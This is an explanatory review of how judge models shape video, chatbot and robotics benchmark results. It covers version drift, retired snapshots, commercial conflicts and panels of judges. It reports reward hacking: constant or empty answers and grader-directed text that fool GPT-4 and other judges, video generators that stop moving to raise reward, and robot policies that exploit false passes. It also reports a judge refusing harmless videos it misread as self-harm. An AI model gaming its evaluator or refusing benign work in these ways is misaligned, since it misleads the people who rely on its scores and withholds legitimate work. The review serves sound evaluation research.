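The choice of judge can decide whether a benchmark looks nearly solved or still hard. In *VibeVideoBench*, Diao and colleagues counted a task as a strict success only if the video failed none of its core checks. For the same Claude Opus 5.5 videos, the strict success rate was 83.7% when judged by Gemini 4 Argon, 93.3% by Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 51.9% by a mixed panel.

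A small difference in strictness between judges can produce a large gap in pass rates. Suppose a task has 30 core checks and must pass all of them. A judge that fails 0.2% of checks, independently of one another, will pass 94% of tasks, while a judge that fails 2% will pass only 55%.

The panels agreed much more closely on the order of the agents, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between panels on overall quality scores. An absolute success rate, however, means little unless the reader knows which judge produced it. Diao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only the average of the three panels, which is 76.3% for Opus. That average also depends on which judges are on the panels. If a judge as lenient as Flash replaced the mixed panel, the average would rise to 90% without any change in the videos.

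Judge drift is a change in scores caused by a change in the judge rather than in the systems judged. A benchmark with a single closed judge is especially exposed to it, because the judge's owner decides when to change the judge.

### An apology that beat real answers

*Beyond Raw Videos* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) tested how well models answer questions about edited videos, such as memes and clips with visual effects. In this kind of test, a judge reads only the model's answer and a reference answer, then scores the model's answer from 0 to 5. Most researchers were using GPT-3.5 as the judge, so Xu and colleagues checked it by answering every question with the same apology, which said the model couldn't help identify what was in the video.

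The table shows the results on an established set of video questions, the Video-ChatGPT benchmark.

| Answers | Correctness: GPT-3.5 as judge | Correctness: GPT-4 as judge | Understanding of time: GPT-3.5 | Understanding of time: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same apology every time | 4.4 | 0.02 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4V | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| LLaMA-VID (open) | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The apology scored higher than both real models when GPT-3.5 was the judge, but almost nothing when GPT-4 was. GPT-3.5's error had also distorted real results, because GPT-4V often apologised instead of answering. On understanding of time, GPT-3.5 scored GPT-4V well above LLaMA-VID, while GPT-4 scored it below. When the researchers filtered out apologies, GPT-4V's score from GPT-3.5 fell from 3.4 to 2.1, so the apologies explain most of the reversal.

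The ranking still depended on the judge after this filtering. The next table shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted on ActivityNet-QA, another set of video questions.

| Model | GPT-3.5 as judge | GPT-4 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 55.4% | 43.1% | −12.3 |
| LLaMA-VID on Mistral, with new training data | 53.5% | 42.2% | −11.3 |
| LLaMA-VID | 50.4% | 42.8% | −7.6 |
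| Video-LLaVA | 49.7% | 42.6% | −7.1 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 48.3% | 39.7% | −8.6 |
| LLaMA-VID on Mistral | 47.1% | 39.8% | −7.3 |
| VideoChat | 44.1% | 29.4% | −14.7 |

The researchers' own model, in the second row, fell from second place to fourth. The apparent benefit of their training data also shrank, from 6.4 percentage points to 2.4. Under GPT-4, the top four models are within a point of one another, so their exact order means little. Although the apology test proves that GPT-3.5 made a serious mistake, GPT-4 may still have ranked the real models incorrectly.

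### The same name, a different judge

The judge can change even if the benchmark's code doesn't. Many researchers requested their judge by the name "gpt-3.5-turbo", an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer version of the model at any time. Wu (2024) found in *FreeVA* that the alias had already referred to three versions, from March 2023, June 2023 and January 2024, and scored one video question-answering system with each.

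| Test | March 2023 version | June 2023 version | January 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 82.4% | 71.8% | 74.4% |
| MSRVTT-QA | 73.6% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| ActivityNet-QA | 59.1% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

The switch from March to June lowered the system's score by 14.4 points on one test and 4.6 on another. The next switch raised two of the three scores and lowered the other, so no single correction could convert old scores into new ones.

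Differences of this size can reverse a comparison between papers. *VaQuitA* (2023) used the March version to compare its video model fairly with earlier work, and reported 74.6% accuracy on MSVD-QA. A smaller version of Wu's system scored 81.5% with the March judge but 71.2% with the June one. Comparing Wu's June score with VaQuitA's March score would put Wu's system 3.4 points behind, although it was 6.9 points ahead when both were scored by the March judge. Many papers didn't state which version they had used, so Wu had to guess from their dates.

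Some tests were much less sensitive. On the Video-ChatGPT benchmark, none of the system's five scores differed by more than 0.02 points between the three versions. But Xu and colleagues found large changes on the same benchmark when they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Scores that are stable across versions of one model can therefore still change when a different model is the judge.

### Snapshots and retirement

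Researchers can avoid a silent version change by requesting a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of an alias. The snapshot is meant to stay the same until the owner retires it. After that, outsiders can't normally rerun the judge.

OpenAI announces a model's shutdown date in advance. Until that date, it calls the model "deprecated", but researchers can still use it. The table combines the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page with a version from mid-November.

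| GPT-4-class snapshot | Shutdown date | Available in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-vision-preview (GPT-4V) | 6 December 2024 | No |
| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | No |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | No |
| gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 | No |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 | No |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 January 2027 | Yes |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 | Yes |
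| gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 | 14 January 2027 | Yes |

The October dates come from the August schedule, and by mid-November the page no longer listed these models among the upcoming shutdowns. "No" refers to the ordinary service, because OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

Several results in video research already depend on judge models that are no longer available. Xu and colleagues used gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for the ActivityNet-QA comparison. *LLaVA-MLB* (2025), which adapts an image model to video, used gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 on three sets of video questions. That snapshot had the same October shutdown date as gpt-4-0613. OpenAI no longer offers any of the three versions that Wu compared, so a new system can't be scored by the same judges as the systems in that table. In October 2026, a user of OpenAI's developer forum was looking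 for archived outputs and benchmark data from the June 2023 version.

The more recent judges GPT-5 and o3 will also shut down soon, on 11 December 2026. GPT-5 judged the robot rollouts in *OSCAR*, and o3 agreed with people most closely of the nine judges compared in *RULER-Bench*. Snapshots may also be staying available for less time. Going by the dates in their names, gpt-4-0613 lasted about 40 months and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will last 29, but GPT-5 will last only 16.

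OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before shutting down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. But it announced the January shutdown of GPT-4o only three months ahead. Preview models may get as little as two weeks' notice.

A model can also disappear from one product and remain in another. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but made no change at that time to the API that benchmarks use. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, set its own retirement dates. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements*, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 were to remain until January 2025, four months after OpenAI's shutdown date. But starting in November 2024, Azure would move customers who had turned on automatic updates to the January 2024 version. A benchmark using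 automatic updates could have scored some systems with one judge and the rest with another.

### What needs scoring again

When a benchmark's maintainers replace its judge, they have to rescore every system they want to compare, including the old ones. Scoring only new entries with the new judge would mix two scales on one leaderboard. In Xu and colleagues' test, changing the judge lowered some models' scores by 7 points and others by almost 15, so subtracting an average difference from the old scores wouldn't correct the ranking.

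Rescoring requires the original outputs. If a benchmark's maintainers kept only the scores, they would have to generate the videos again, and the generator may also have changed or disappeared. OpenAI scheduled the removal of Sora 2 from its API for September 2026. After that, maintainers who tested Sora 2 through the API and deleted the clips won't be able to update its scores.

The human labels remain valid because they describe the videos, not the judge. The new judge must still grade those labelled videos, since its true and false positive rates will differ from the old judge's. Any pass mark needs the same check. If a team rejects videos that score below 3.5, a more lenient judge will pass more videos at the same cutoff.

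Some effects of the old judge are built into the benchmark. StoryEval, a 2024 test of short video stories, used GPT-4o's scores to sort its prompts into easy and hard groups, and discarded prompts on which GPT-4o agreed poorly with people. A different judge would have produced different groups and probably a different set of prompts.

It's best to run the old and new judges on the same saved outputs before the old one shuts down. For a benchmark that uses GPT-4o, that means before 14 January 2027. Suppose the difference between the two judges' scores for a video has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With 250 videos from one system, the benchmark can estimate the average change in that system's scores to within about 0.1 points. It needs a separate estimate for each system.

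Two teams that both follow the owner's advice on a replacement can end up with different judges, depending on when they switch. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By November, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

Claude Opus 5.5 judged all five world models that Scardecchia and Yang tested, so readers can compare those results with one another, but not with GPT-4o's results in the original WorldGym study.

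### When the judge won't answer

A judge can also leave gaps in the results by refusing to grade some videos. *Is Your World Simulator a Good Story Presenter?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced StoryEval, which has 423 prompts describing stories of two to four events, such as a person putting an elephant in a refrigerator. GPT-4o describes the video's frames, then marks each event as completed or not. The video's score is the share of events marked completed.

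GPT-4o refused to grade some harmless videos because it misclassified them as self-harm, violence or sexual content. One prompt asked for a video of a chef slicing vegetables and tossing them into a salad. Some generators drew the knife and hands tangled together, and GPT-4o classified the result as self-harm.

Wang and colleagues removed prompts for which more than two generators received no verdict, not counting ModelScope, an early generator that failed on more than 50 prompts. They also removed prompts in which a facial expression counted as an event. They report that GPT-4o blurs faces in the images it receives, so it always marked a smile or tears as missing. The judge's safety rules therefore limited what the benchmark could test.

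Some verdicts were still missing after this filtering and counted as zero. The table shows how much that affected each generator. The fourth column leaves out the missing verdicts, and the last column shows scores from an open judge, LLaVA-OV-Chat-72B, which graded every video it received.

| Generator | No verdict from GPT-4o | GPT-4o score, missing counted as zero | GPT-4o score, missing left out | Open judge's score |
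|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 1.5 | 1.7% | 40.1% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Hailuo | 0.9% | 35.1% | 35.4% | 41.0% |
| Vchitect 2.0 | 1.7% | 21.7% | 22.1% | 31.6% |
| Pika 1.5 | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 25.0% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 0.0% | 17.9% | 17.9% | 23.6% |
| CogVideoX-5B | 5.2% | 16.4% | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Pyramid-Flow | 0.5% | 16.0% | 16.1% | 20.3% |
| EasyAnimate v4 | 1.7% | 13.3% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| VideoCrafter2 | 0.9% | 12.2% | 12.3% | 14.7% |
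| ModelScope | 7.8% | 9.8% | 10.6% | 15.2% |
| Open-Sora-Plan 1.3.0 | 0.2% | 9.4% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

If r is the share of missing verdicts, then

score with missing counted as zero = (1 − r) × average score of the judged videos

Leaving out the missing verdicts instead of counting them as zero doesn't change the ranking here, but neither method is clearly right. Counting a refusal as zero lowers the generator's score for a decision the judge made. Leaving it out can inflate a weak generator's score, because badly drawn hands and knives are more likely to cause a refusal. If the 5.2% of CogVideoX videos without verdicts had all completed their stories, CogVideoX's score would be 21.6% and it would rise from sixth place to fourth. This is very unlikely, because it usually completes only about a sixth of its events.

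The published rates combine refusals by GPT-4o with cases where the generator produced no video. Hailuo, for example, sometimes declined to show children's faces. A benchmark should count the two separately, because a score of zero is reasonable when the generator produced nothing.

Missing verdicts can also cause judge drift. Suppose a judge refuses to grade 5% of a generator's videos, and the generator scores 40% on the rest. If refusals count as zero, its published score is 38%. If a new judge grades every video and scores the refused ones about the same as the others, the published score will rise to about 40%, and the generator will seem to have improved.

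### How an open judge compared

The open judge's scores were 4.8 points higher than GPT-4o's on average, but it ranked the models in almost the same order (ρ = 0.98), with only two pairs of neighbours changing places. Refusals don't explain most of the difference in scores. CogVideoX had many missing verdicts, but the open judge scored it only 3.5 points higher than GPT-4o did, compared with almost 10 points higher for Vchitect.

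Part of the difference may come from the voting rule. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times and counted an event only if all three runs confirmed it. They ran the open judge only twice, so events had fewer chances to be rejected.

GPT-4o was too generous when its runs were averaged. Requiring three yeses instead reduced the typical gap between its scores and people's from 14 points to 5. A stricter judge might not need this voting rule, which could make it reject events that really happened. A team that replaces GPT-4o would therefore have to test the rule again as well as the new model.

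The two judges also agreed less on the hard prompts, where the rank correlation fell to 0.71. Prompts had been classed as hard because GPT-4o gave low scores on them, and the generators' scores on these prompts were so close that even small disagreements could change the generators' ranking. Kling's lead over Hailuo, the other leading generator, also shrank from 5.0 points with GPT-4o as the judge to 0.7 with the open judge.

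### When access stops without warning

Providers usually announce the date when they will retire a model, but a government can cut off access much faster. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

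A benchmark with one of these models as its only judge could not have scored a new system for 19 days. If access had ended after six of nine systems were scored, its maintainers could not have just switched to another model for the last three. They would have had to wait or score all nine again.

A downloaded open judge would have avoided the interruption.

### A competitor as the judge

A company whose model judges a benchmark may also sell one of the systems being judged. Google, for example, makes both the Gemini judges and the Veo video generators. This commercial interest is a separate problem from self-preference, because even if the model scores fairly, its owner controls when it changes, what it refuses to grade and who can use it.

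The judge's owner may also have better information than its competitors. Before releasing a generator, it can test it against the judge, including versions of the judge that outsiders can't use. The benchmark also has to send competitors' outputs to the owner's servers. Contracts may restrict how the company uses them, but outsiders would struggle to detect a breach.

StoryEval had no direct conflict of this kind, because OpenAI made the judge but none of the eleven generators. *VibeVideoBench* had one, because Google's models formed two of the three judging panels and Google had two agents in the contest. Anthropic also had two agents but no judge. There is little sign that the conflict helped Google, since Anthropic's agents came second and third on the quality of delivered videos, ahead of both Google agents.

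This is reassuring about one benchmark, and none of these studies found that a company had adjusted a judge to favour its own products. But a benchmark that ranks commercial rivals shouldn't depend on one of them choosing not to do so, especially if the results affect sales.

### What outsiders can check

Researchers can test a closed judge by changing its inputs and comparing its verdicts, as Xu and colleagues did with the apology. But they can't examine its weights or training data, or confirm exactly what happens to a video before the model receives it. With the blurred faces in StoryEval, for example, they can't tell from the outside whether the judge is unable to recognise a smile or never received a clear picture of it.

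A benchmark's maintainers can detect many changes in the judge by having it regrade a fixed set of outputs at regular intervals. Some verdicts will differ between runs even when the judge hasn't changed, so the maintainers must first measure how often that happens. If 3% of verdicts normally differ, then about 15 of 500 independent checks should differ, and rarely more than 23. If 60 differ, the judge has almost certainly changed.

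The verdicts have to be compared check by check, because the judge can change without changing the overall pass rate, for example if 30 passes become failures and 30 failures become passes. Even then, the test can't show why the verdicts changed or detect a change that affects only videos unlike those in the fixed set.

Open weights let researchers confirm that they are running the same model as before and study its internal calculations, but those calculations may not explain why the judge passed a particular video.

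### Why benchmarks still choose closed judges

Closed judges have often been more accurate than open ones. In *RoboJudge*, for example, Gemini 3.7 Flash's physics scores followed people's scores much more closely than those of the open Qwen3.5-27B did. Keeping a less accurate judge for consistency would also preserve its mistakes. GPT-3.5 gave consistent results on the Video-ChatGPT benchmark across three versions, but it also gave an apology 4.4 out of 5. Replacing it with GPT-4 was the right decision, even though new scores could no longer be compared with older ones.

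A widely available closed judge can also let different teams score their models in the same way. VaQuitA could compare its model with several earlier ones because the same version of GPT-3.5 was available. If each team had trained its own judge, the comparison would have required obtaining and running every one of them.

A closed judge is also easier to set up. Wang and colleagues chose the 72-billion-parameter version of their open judge because the 7-billion version did much worse on the unclear videos that weaker generators produce. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model's weights alone take up about 144 gigabytes of memory. Wu reports that a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor was enough for the experiments in *FreeVA*, because OpenAI's servers ran the judge.

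These advantages are strongest in a short study that scores every system with the same snapshot within a few weeks. A leaderboard that accepts new entries for years will probably last longer than its judge, so its builders need to save every output and budget for rescoring from the start.

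## What happens when systems are trained or tuned to satisfy the judge?

A judge that rarely marks failures as successes in a benchmark can do so for most of a system's failures once researchers train that system on the judge's verdicts. Training makes the outputs that the judge marks as successes more common, including those it marks by mistake. This has ruined some training runs, but a robot policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts performed better on real robots.

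### Why the top score is partly a mistake

Suppose a developer generates 100 videos for one request and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the video's real quality plus the judge's error, so the winner may be good, overrated or both. If quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of that lead will come from better quality. Scores are inflated in the same way when a developer tries many prompts or settings and reports the version that the judge scores highest.

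Training repeats this selection many times. Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the judge passes every success but also 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 10 successes and about 50 failures, so only about 17% of the attempts it passes are successes. The policy then learns to reproduce that mix.

The result depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. In the table, "random errors" means that every failure has a 5% chance of passing. "Consistent error" means that the judge always passes one kind of failure, such as a gripper holding an object just short of the basket, and that this kind makes up 5% of failures at the start.

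| Rounds of training | Random errors: real success | Random errors: judged success | Consistent error: real success | Consistent error: judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| 1 | 17% | 21% | 17% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 81% | 17% | 100% |
| 3 | 99% | 99% | 17% | 100% |

Random judging errors hardly matter by the end of training, because real successes pass every time and failures don't. If the judge always passes a certain kind of failure, every attempt passes after one round of training, and the judge's scores give the policy no further signal to improve. The false positive rate has then risen from 5% to 100%, because the only failures left are the kind the judge always passes. Correcting the judged success rate with the original 5% would still give 100%, even though some attempts fail.

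Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system earns a higher reward without getting better at the task. Real policies don't copy the attempts the judge passed so exactly, but the example shows why a low error rate before training is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train on.

### Answers with no content

GPT-4 gave almost no credit to the repeated apology that fooled GPT-3.5, but other constant answers could fool it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted one irrelevant text as the answer to every question in three chatbot benchmarks judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the text won 76.9% of its comparisons (86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length), compared with 51.3% (57.5% corrected) for the best verified model. On MT-Bench, it scored 9.55 out of 10.

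Giving every question the same self-praising answer won less than 1% of comparisons. The winning text made GPT-4 misread the grading prompt. The researchers had refined that text by testing many variations on GPT-4, and they didn't need to see the benchmarks' questions to do so.

A model can learn to exploit such weaknesses during training without anyone looking for them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model being trained on reasoning questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just the opening phrase of a solution. The judge kept accepting them, even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. On one set of questions, the most effective of ten replies that contained no answer fooled GPT-4o 28.9% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 about 3 to 4% of the time.

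To fix this, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 180,000 examples, including 20,000 empty openings labelled as wrong. The new judges accepted almost none of the empty replies on that set, and the smaller one agreed well with people on ordinary answers (kappa 0.90). On a different set, the larger one still accepted some empty replies about 5% of the time, which may be enough for a system to learn to exploit during training.

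General-purpose judges have also become more likely to penalize attempts to influence them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) added text aimed at the grader, such as a note that someone had verified the answer, to wrong answers. Most of the language-model judges counted this against the answer. The accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, but the added text always marked the wrong answer, so the gain doesn't mean Haiku had become better at judging content. A small open judge, Qwen3.5-4B, was still easy to fool. The test used fixed texts, so it doesn't show how these judges would handle text that an attacker had refined against them.

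*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes checking a judge by showing it two identical answers. Any preference must then come from the judge. A video benchmark could use two copies of the same clip. It could also submit a black screen for every request and confirm that the black screen gets the lowest score.

### Video generators trained on a score

The clearest examples in video involve reward models (scoring models trained on preference data) rather than prompted language models. But a generator can exploit any fixed scorer in the same way.

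In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the video generator Wan2.1 on a fixed reward model's scores and tracked other automatic measures.

| Training steps | Reward | Motion | Picture quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The reward rose while the motion score fell by more than half. Consistency improved, probably because a subject that barely moves is easy to keep the same. By step 500, the reward model scored the generated videos higher than real ones (0.753 against 0.554).

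Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator producing videos unlike any the reward model had learned from. To prevent this, they keep retraining the reward model on the generator's latest videos, along with good and bad real ones. This prevented the collapse. After 600 steps, the motion score was 86.7 and the average of six measures had risen from 81.4 to 84.1, but picture quality, at 64.4, was still lower than before training.

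Other studies found similar problems. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a generator trained on a reward model called VideoAlign improved at first on a separate test suite, VBench-2.0, and then declined. When the generator was trained on PickScore, a scorer for images, its results soon fell far below their starting level. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) reports a training method that did well on the reward model's scores for picture and motion but showed "significant reward hacking". *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (2025) reports that, as training goes on, scores become high for all of a generator's videos and stop distinguishing between them, so the generator learns little from them.

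*CoRe* and *Diffusion-DRF* measured the decline with automatic test suites, which also make mistakes, so their results don't prove that people would have preferred the earlier videos. A blind human comparison of clips from before, during and after training would be much stronger evidence.

*Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) compared its judges with people and found no clear reward hacking. Three judges answered 4 to 12 questions about each animation, and their majority answers determined the reward. People agreed with the judges on 100% of the original model's outputs, 88.2% after the model had learned from examples, and 88.7% after training on the reward. The drop from 100% is not very worrying, since the original model sometimes produced no playable video, which is easy to judge. Training on the reward didn't reduce agreement, but these figures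 don't show whether the remaining disagreements had shifted towards false passes, as they would under reward hacking.

### What did people confirm about VideoGen-Agent?

In *VideoGen-Agent*, Li and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro both to train their agent and to grade it. Gemini's score for the finished video made up half of the training reward, and the rest depended on correct formatting and sensible use of tools. Gemini then graded the agent on the benchmark using the same rubrics. It had also written about half of the example runs the agent first learned from.

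Gemini scored the underlying video generator at 56.5 out of 100. It scored the agent at 69.2 after the agent learned from the examples and at 75.6 after training on the reward.

Two comparisons used human votes instead of Gemini, with 400 votes in each. People preferred the finished agent's videos to those of its underlying generator 88% of the time. When the agent had better generation tools, they preferred its videos to those of the strongest competing generator 84.3% of the time. This is good evidence for the whole system, which can search the web and find reference pictures before it makes a video. But neither comparison tested the agent before and after training on the reward, so only Gemini's judgments support the 6.4-point gain from that training.

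Reward hacking probably doesn't explain most of the gain. When the researchers left Gemini's video score out of the reward, the agent still reached 73.3, only 2.3 points lower. They may already have the human votes to settle the question, because their study of Gemini's agreement with people included videos from both versions of the agent. They could report how often people preferred the later version.

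### A robot policy trained on GPT-4o's verdicts

*World-Gymnast* tested its policy outside the world model that it had trained in. The policy made eight attempts at a task in the world model, all from the same starting picture, and GPT-4o gave each one a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Training then made the actions in an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (attempt's score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores

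If GPT-4o passes two of the eight, those two each get an advantage of about +1.6, whether or not they actually succeeded, and the other six each get about −0.5.

The researchers then tested the trained policy on physical robots through AutoEval, an automated testing platform, with 50 trials per task. For comparison, they trained a policy in SIMPLER, a conventional software simulator that didn't use GPT-4o's verdicts.

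| Task on the real robot | Before training | Trained with GPT-4o in the world model | Trained in SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 62% | 74% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 72% | 32% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 78% | 40% |

The gains persisted on three of the four tasks. The drawer-opening gain could be chance, since the standard errors are 10 and 4 points, but the eggplant gains are far too large for that. The result is more impressive because none of the four tasks was in the policy's training set. AutoEval's automatic scoring may make errors, but the policy couldn't benefit in AutoEval's tests from an object that the world model had moved by mistake.

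This training may have succeeded partly because the policy was already fairly capable. A judge passed 58% of its attempts in the world model beforehand, so many of the attempts that GPT-4o rewarded were probably real successes. In the worked example, real successes were rare and false ones outnumbered them.

A judge's approval wasn't enough by itself, though. The researchers also generated rollouts in the world model, kept the ones a judge passed, and trained the policy to imitate them. On the real robot, this policy averaged 29% over the four tasks, about the same as before. The researchers suggest that the policy learned from the world model's errors and the judge's false passes.

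### When the judge rewards stopping early

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using an open model as the judge. The judge often reported success too early, sometimes as soon as the robot had picked up the nut. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Their remedy changes the judge's instruction and leaves the model itself alone. It starts with three to ten recordings of the task done correctly and cuts each one off at every time step. The clips that stop before the task is complete serve as failures. A second model rewrites the instruction repeatedly, and the program keeps a new version if it improves this score:

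score = share of failures recognised + 0.01 × share of successes recognised

Successes carry a tiny weight because false passes are dangerous in training. As a result, an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The researchers therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

The new instructions led to better policies in simulation and worked on a real robot. But the failures used to write them all come from correct runs that stopped too early. A policy in training may discover a different kind of failure, such as pushing the nut behind the peg so that it looks attached from the camera's position.

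### Should a new policy replace the old one?

Some robots improve in a loop where the policy makes attempts, a judge picks out the successes, and the policy trains on those. The judge may also decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested this on three tasks in which a simulated robot puts groceries into a basket. Their judge was a small classifier, retrained in every round on its own labels.

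In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of the new policy's 196 failures as successes. In the examples shown, the gripper was still holding a can at the edge of the basket when the attempt ended, which looks almost the same as success. A copy of the classifier saved before the loop began made the same mistake on these examples, so the weakness was there from the start and training had led the policy to exploit it.

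Huang and colleagues then gave recorded attempts to five other judges: four open Qwen models and RoboReward-8B, a model trained to score robots. The "correct" decision in the table is the result of running the same statistical test on the simulator's record of success.

| Judge | Correct decisions, out of 38 | Share of the 196 failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained in the loop | 35 | 33% |
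| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27 | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27 | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24 | 23% |
| RoboReward-8B | 24 | 42% |

Qwen3-VL-32B correctly identified almost all of the deceptive failures but only 69% of real successes across all the recorded attempts, so it often missed improvements in a policy. The study tested no closed models, and a current GPT, Gemini or Claude model might do better.

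The classifier's lead also depends on which runs are counted. The 38 decisions come from runs that the classifier controlled. On 31 decisions from other runs, the classifier was right 25 times and the best of the other judges was right 23 times.

The outside judges had one clear advantage because the loop did not change them. After a round with no failures to learn from, the retrained classifier accepted all 36 of the next policy's failures, while the other five judges accepted none.

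### A separate judge for evaluation

A common safeguard is to train on one judge and evaluate with another. Huang and colleagues also hide the second judge's data and settings from the training process, which receives only a decision on whether to keep each new policy. In a driving simulation, the training loop's own judge accepted three new policies that the hidden judge rejected, and all three performed worse than their predecessors in a city left out of training. In a different driving loop, the hidden judge accepted all 11 first-round improvements, while the loop's own judge accepted only one.

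The hidden judge in these simulations was the simulator's own scoring, which is much more reliable than a second language model. The results show the value of independent evidence, but using a Gemini model to check a GPT model wouldn't necessarily provide it.

In the worked example with a consistent error, training ends with 17% real successes and 83% failures that the first judge wrongly passes. If a second judge passes 5% of those failures, the measured success rate is 21%, which reveals the problem. If it passes 60% of them, the measured rate is 67%, and if it shares the error completely, the rate is 100%. The second judge's false positive rate on ordinary failures could be 5% in all three cases. A more useful test is therefore to collect outputs that people confirm the training judge wrongly passed, and measure how many the second judge also passes.

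Research on image generators shows both the value and the limits of a second scorer. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training reward and a separate score rose together at first. Later, the separate score stalled or fell, and the generator began adding people nobody had requested and drifting towards an anime style. A developer could have used that turning point as a signal to stop training. But in *GDRO* (2026), a second model's score for how well images matched their prompts rose along with the reward hacking, because it measured much the same thing as the reward. *GDRO* found the second model useful for detecting a trend but not for measuring the hacking precisely.

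A separate judge also loses its independence if developers consult it too often. If they train 20 versions of a system and publish the one the evaluation judge scores highest, they have selected for that judge's errors too, even though they never trained on its scores.

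## Do panels, open judges and human checks reduce the risk?

A panel cancels out errors that its judges make independently, but current models share so many errors that nine of them can be worth little more than two independent judges. Open judges can be as good as closed ones on some tests and much worse on others. People still have to check a sample of the verdicts from either kind.

### Three judges at 80%

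Suppose three judges each give the right verdict on 80% of videos, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

The panel is right 89.6% of the time, and a panel of nine such judges would be right 98% of the time.

Now suppose that 15% of the videos fool all three judges, perhaps because a fake grasp looks real. If each judge is still right on 80% of videos overall, it must be right on about 94% of the rest. The majority is then right on only 84% of all videos, and adding more judges that are fooled by the same videos could not raise that above 85%.

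Sampling frames from a video adds a source of shared error, whichever models are used as judges. If every judge receives the same frames, they all miss whatever happens between those frames. Giving each judge frames from slightly different moments would reduce this problem without using more frames.

### The first panel

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller ones from different companies. Their panel consisted of GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's Command R. The judges compared written answers with a reference answer, and the majority decided. The table shows agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on three sets of questions.

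| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost about one-eighth to one-seventh as much. It also scored the competing models more evenly. On questions that needed several searches, the gap between the accuracy scores it gave and those people gave had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across models, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

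Most of the panel's lead over GPT-4 didn't come from voting, though. Haiku alone had a kappa within 0.014 of the panel's on every set and slightly higher on one. GPT-4 was also given a prompt that suited it badly, and an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. Verga and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes one of the three judges, but there is little sign in the table that this mattered.

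### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli then used a formula from survey statistics:

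effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

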